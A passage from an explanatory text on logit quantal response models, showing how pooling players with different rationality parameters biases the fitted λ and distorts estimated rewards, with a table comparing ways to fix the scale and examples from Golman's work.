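When the payoff gap is tiny, the fitted λ is almost equal to the average λ. As the gap grows, the fitted λ under the logit rule approaches the lowest λ in the population, because the careless players make nearly all the mistakes.

Golman's theorem doesn't cover games with more actions, but he simulated 8,013 cases with the logit rule. The fitted λ was below the true mean in 93% of them and averaged 85% of that mean across all cases.

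The effect on estimated rewards depends on how the observer fixes the scale. In the earlier game, the row player receives θ1 for choosing action 1, plus θ2 whenever the column player chooses action 1. The row player's payoff gap is θ1 and the column player's is θ2, whatever the other player does. If the true rewards are (1, 3) and players in both roles come from the mixed population above, the log-ratio equations give θ/τ = (1.67, 3.72).

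| How the observer fixes the scale | τ | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, with τ defined as 1 divided by the average λ | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Temperature fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.86 |
| Correct length, √10 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 2.88 |

Fixing the temperature makes both estimated rewards too small, by 16% and 38%. Fixing the length makes the players look too noisy, the smaller reward too large and the larger one slightly too small. In both cases the estimated ratio is 2.2 instead of 3. No normalisation can correct this, because the bias differs for each payoff gap. More data wouldn't help either. The running search game avoids the distortion because the searcher is indifferent. Pooling would preserve the two-to-one ratio of its rewards and bias only their size relative to the temperature.

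The same effect can make people look less rational when the stakes rise. In the mixed population, tripling a payoff gap of 1 lowers the fitted λ from 1.67 to 1.24, although no individual has changed. This might explain part of the decline in λ at higher stakes. It doesn't explain the experiments in which play stayed about the same, because the mixed population still chooses the better action more often when the gap is larger.

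For the same reason, a pooled λ may not predict behaviour in another game. In an experiment Golman uses, 214 people chose between two actions whose payoffs differed by 1, and 90% chose the better one, which gives a fitted λ of 2.20. The same result could come from a population in which half the people have a λ of 1.39 and half have a λ of 461. If that population played the game with all payoffs divided by 100, the fitted λ would be about 108.
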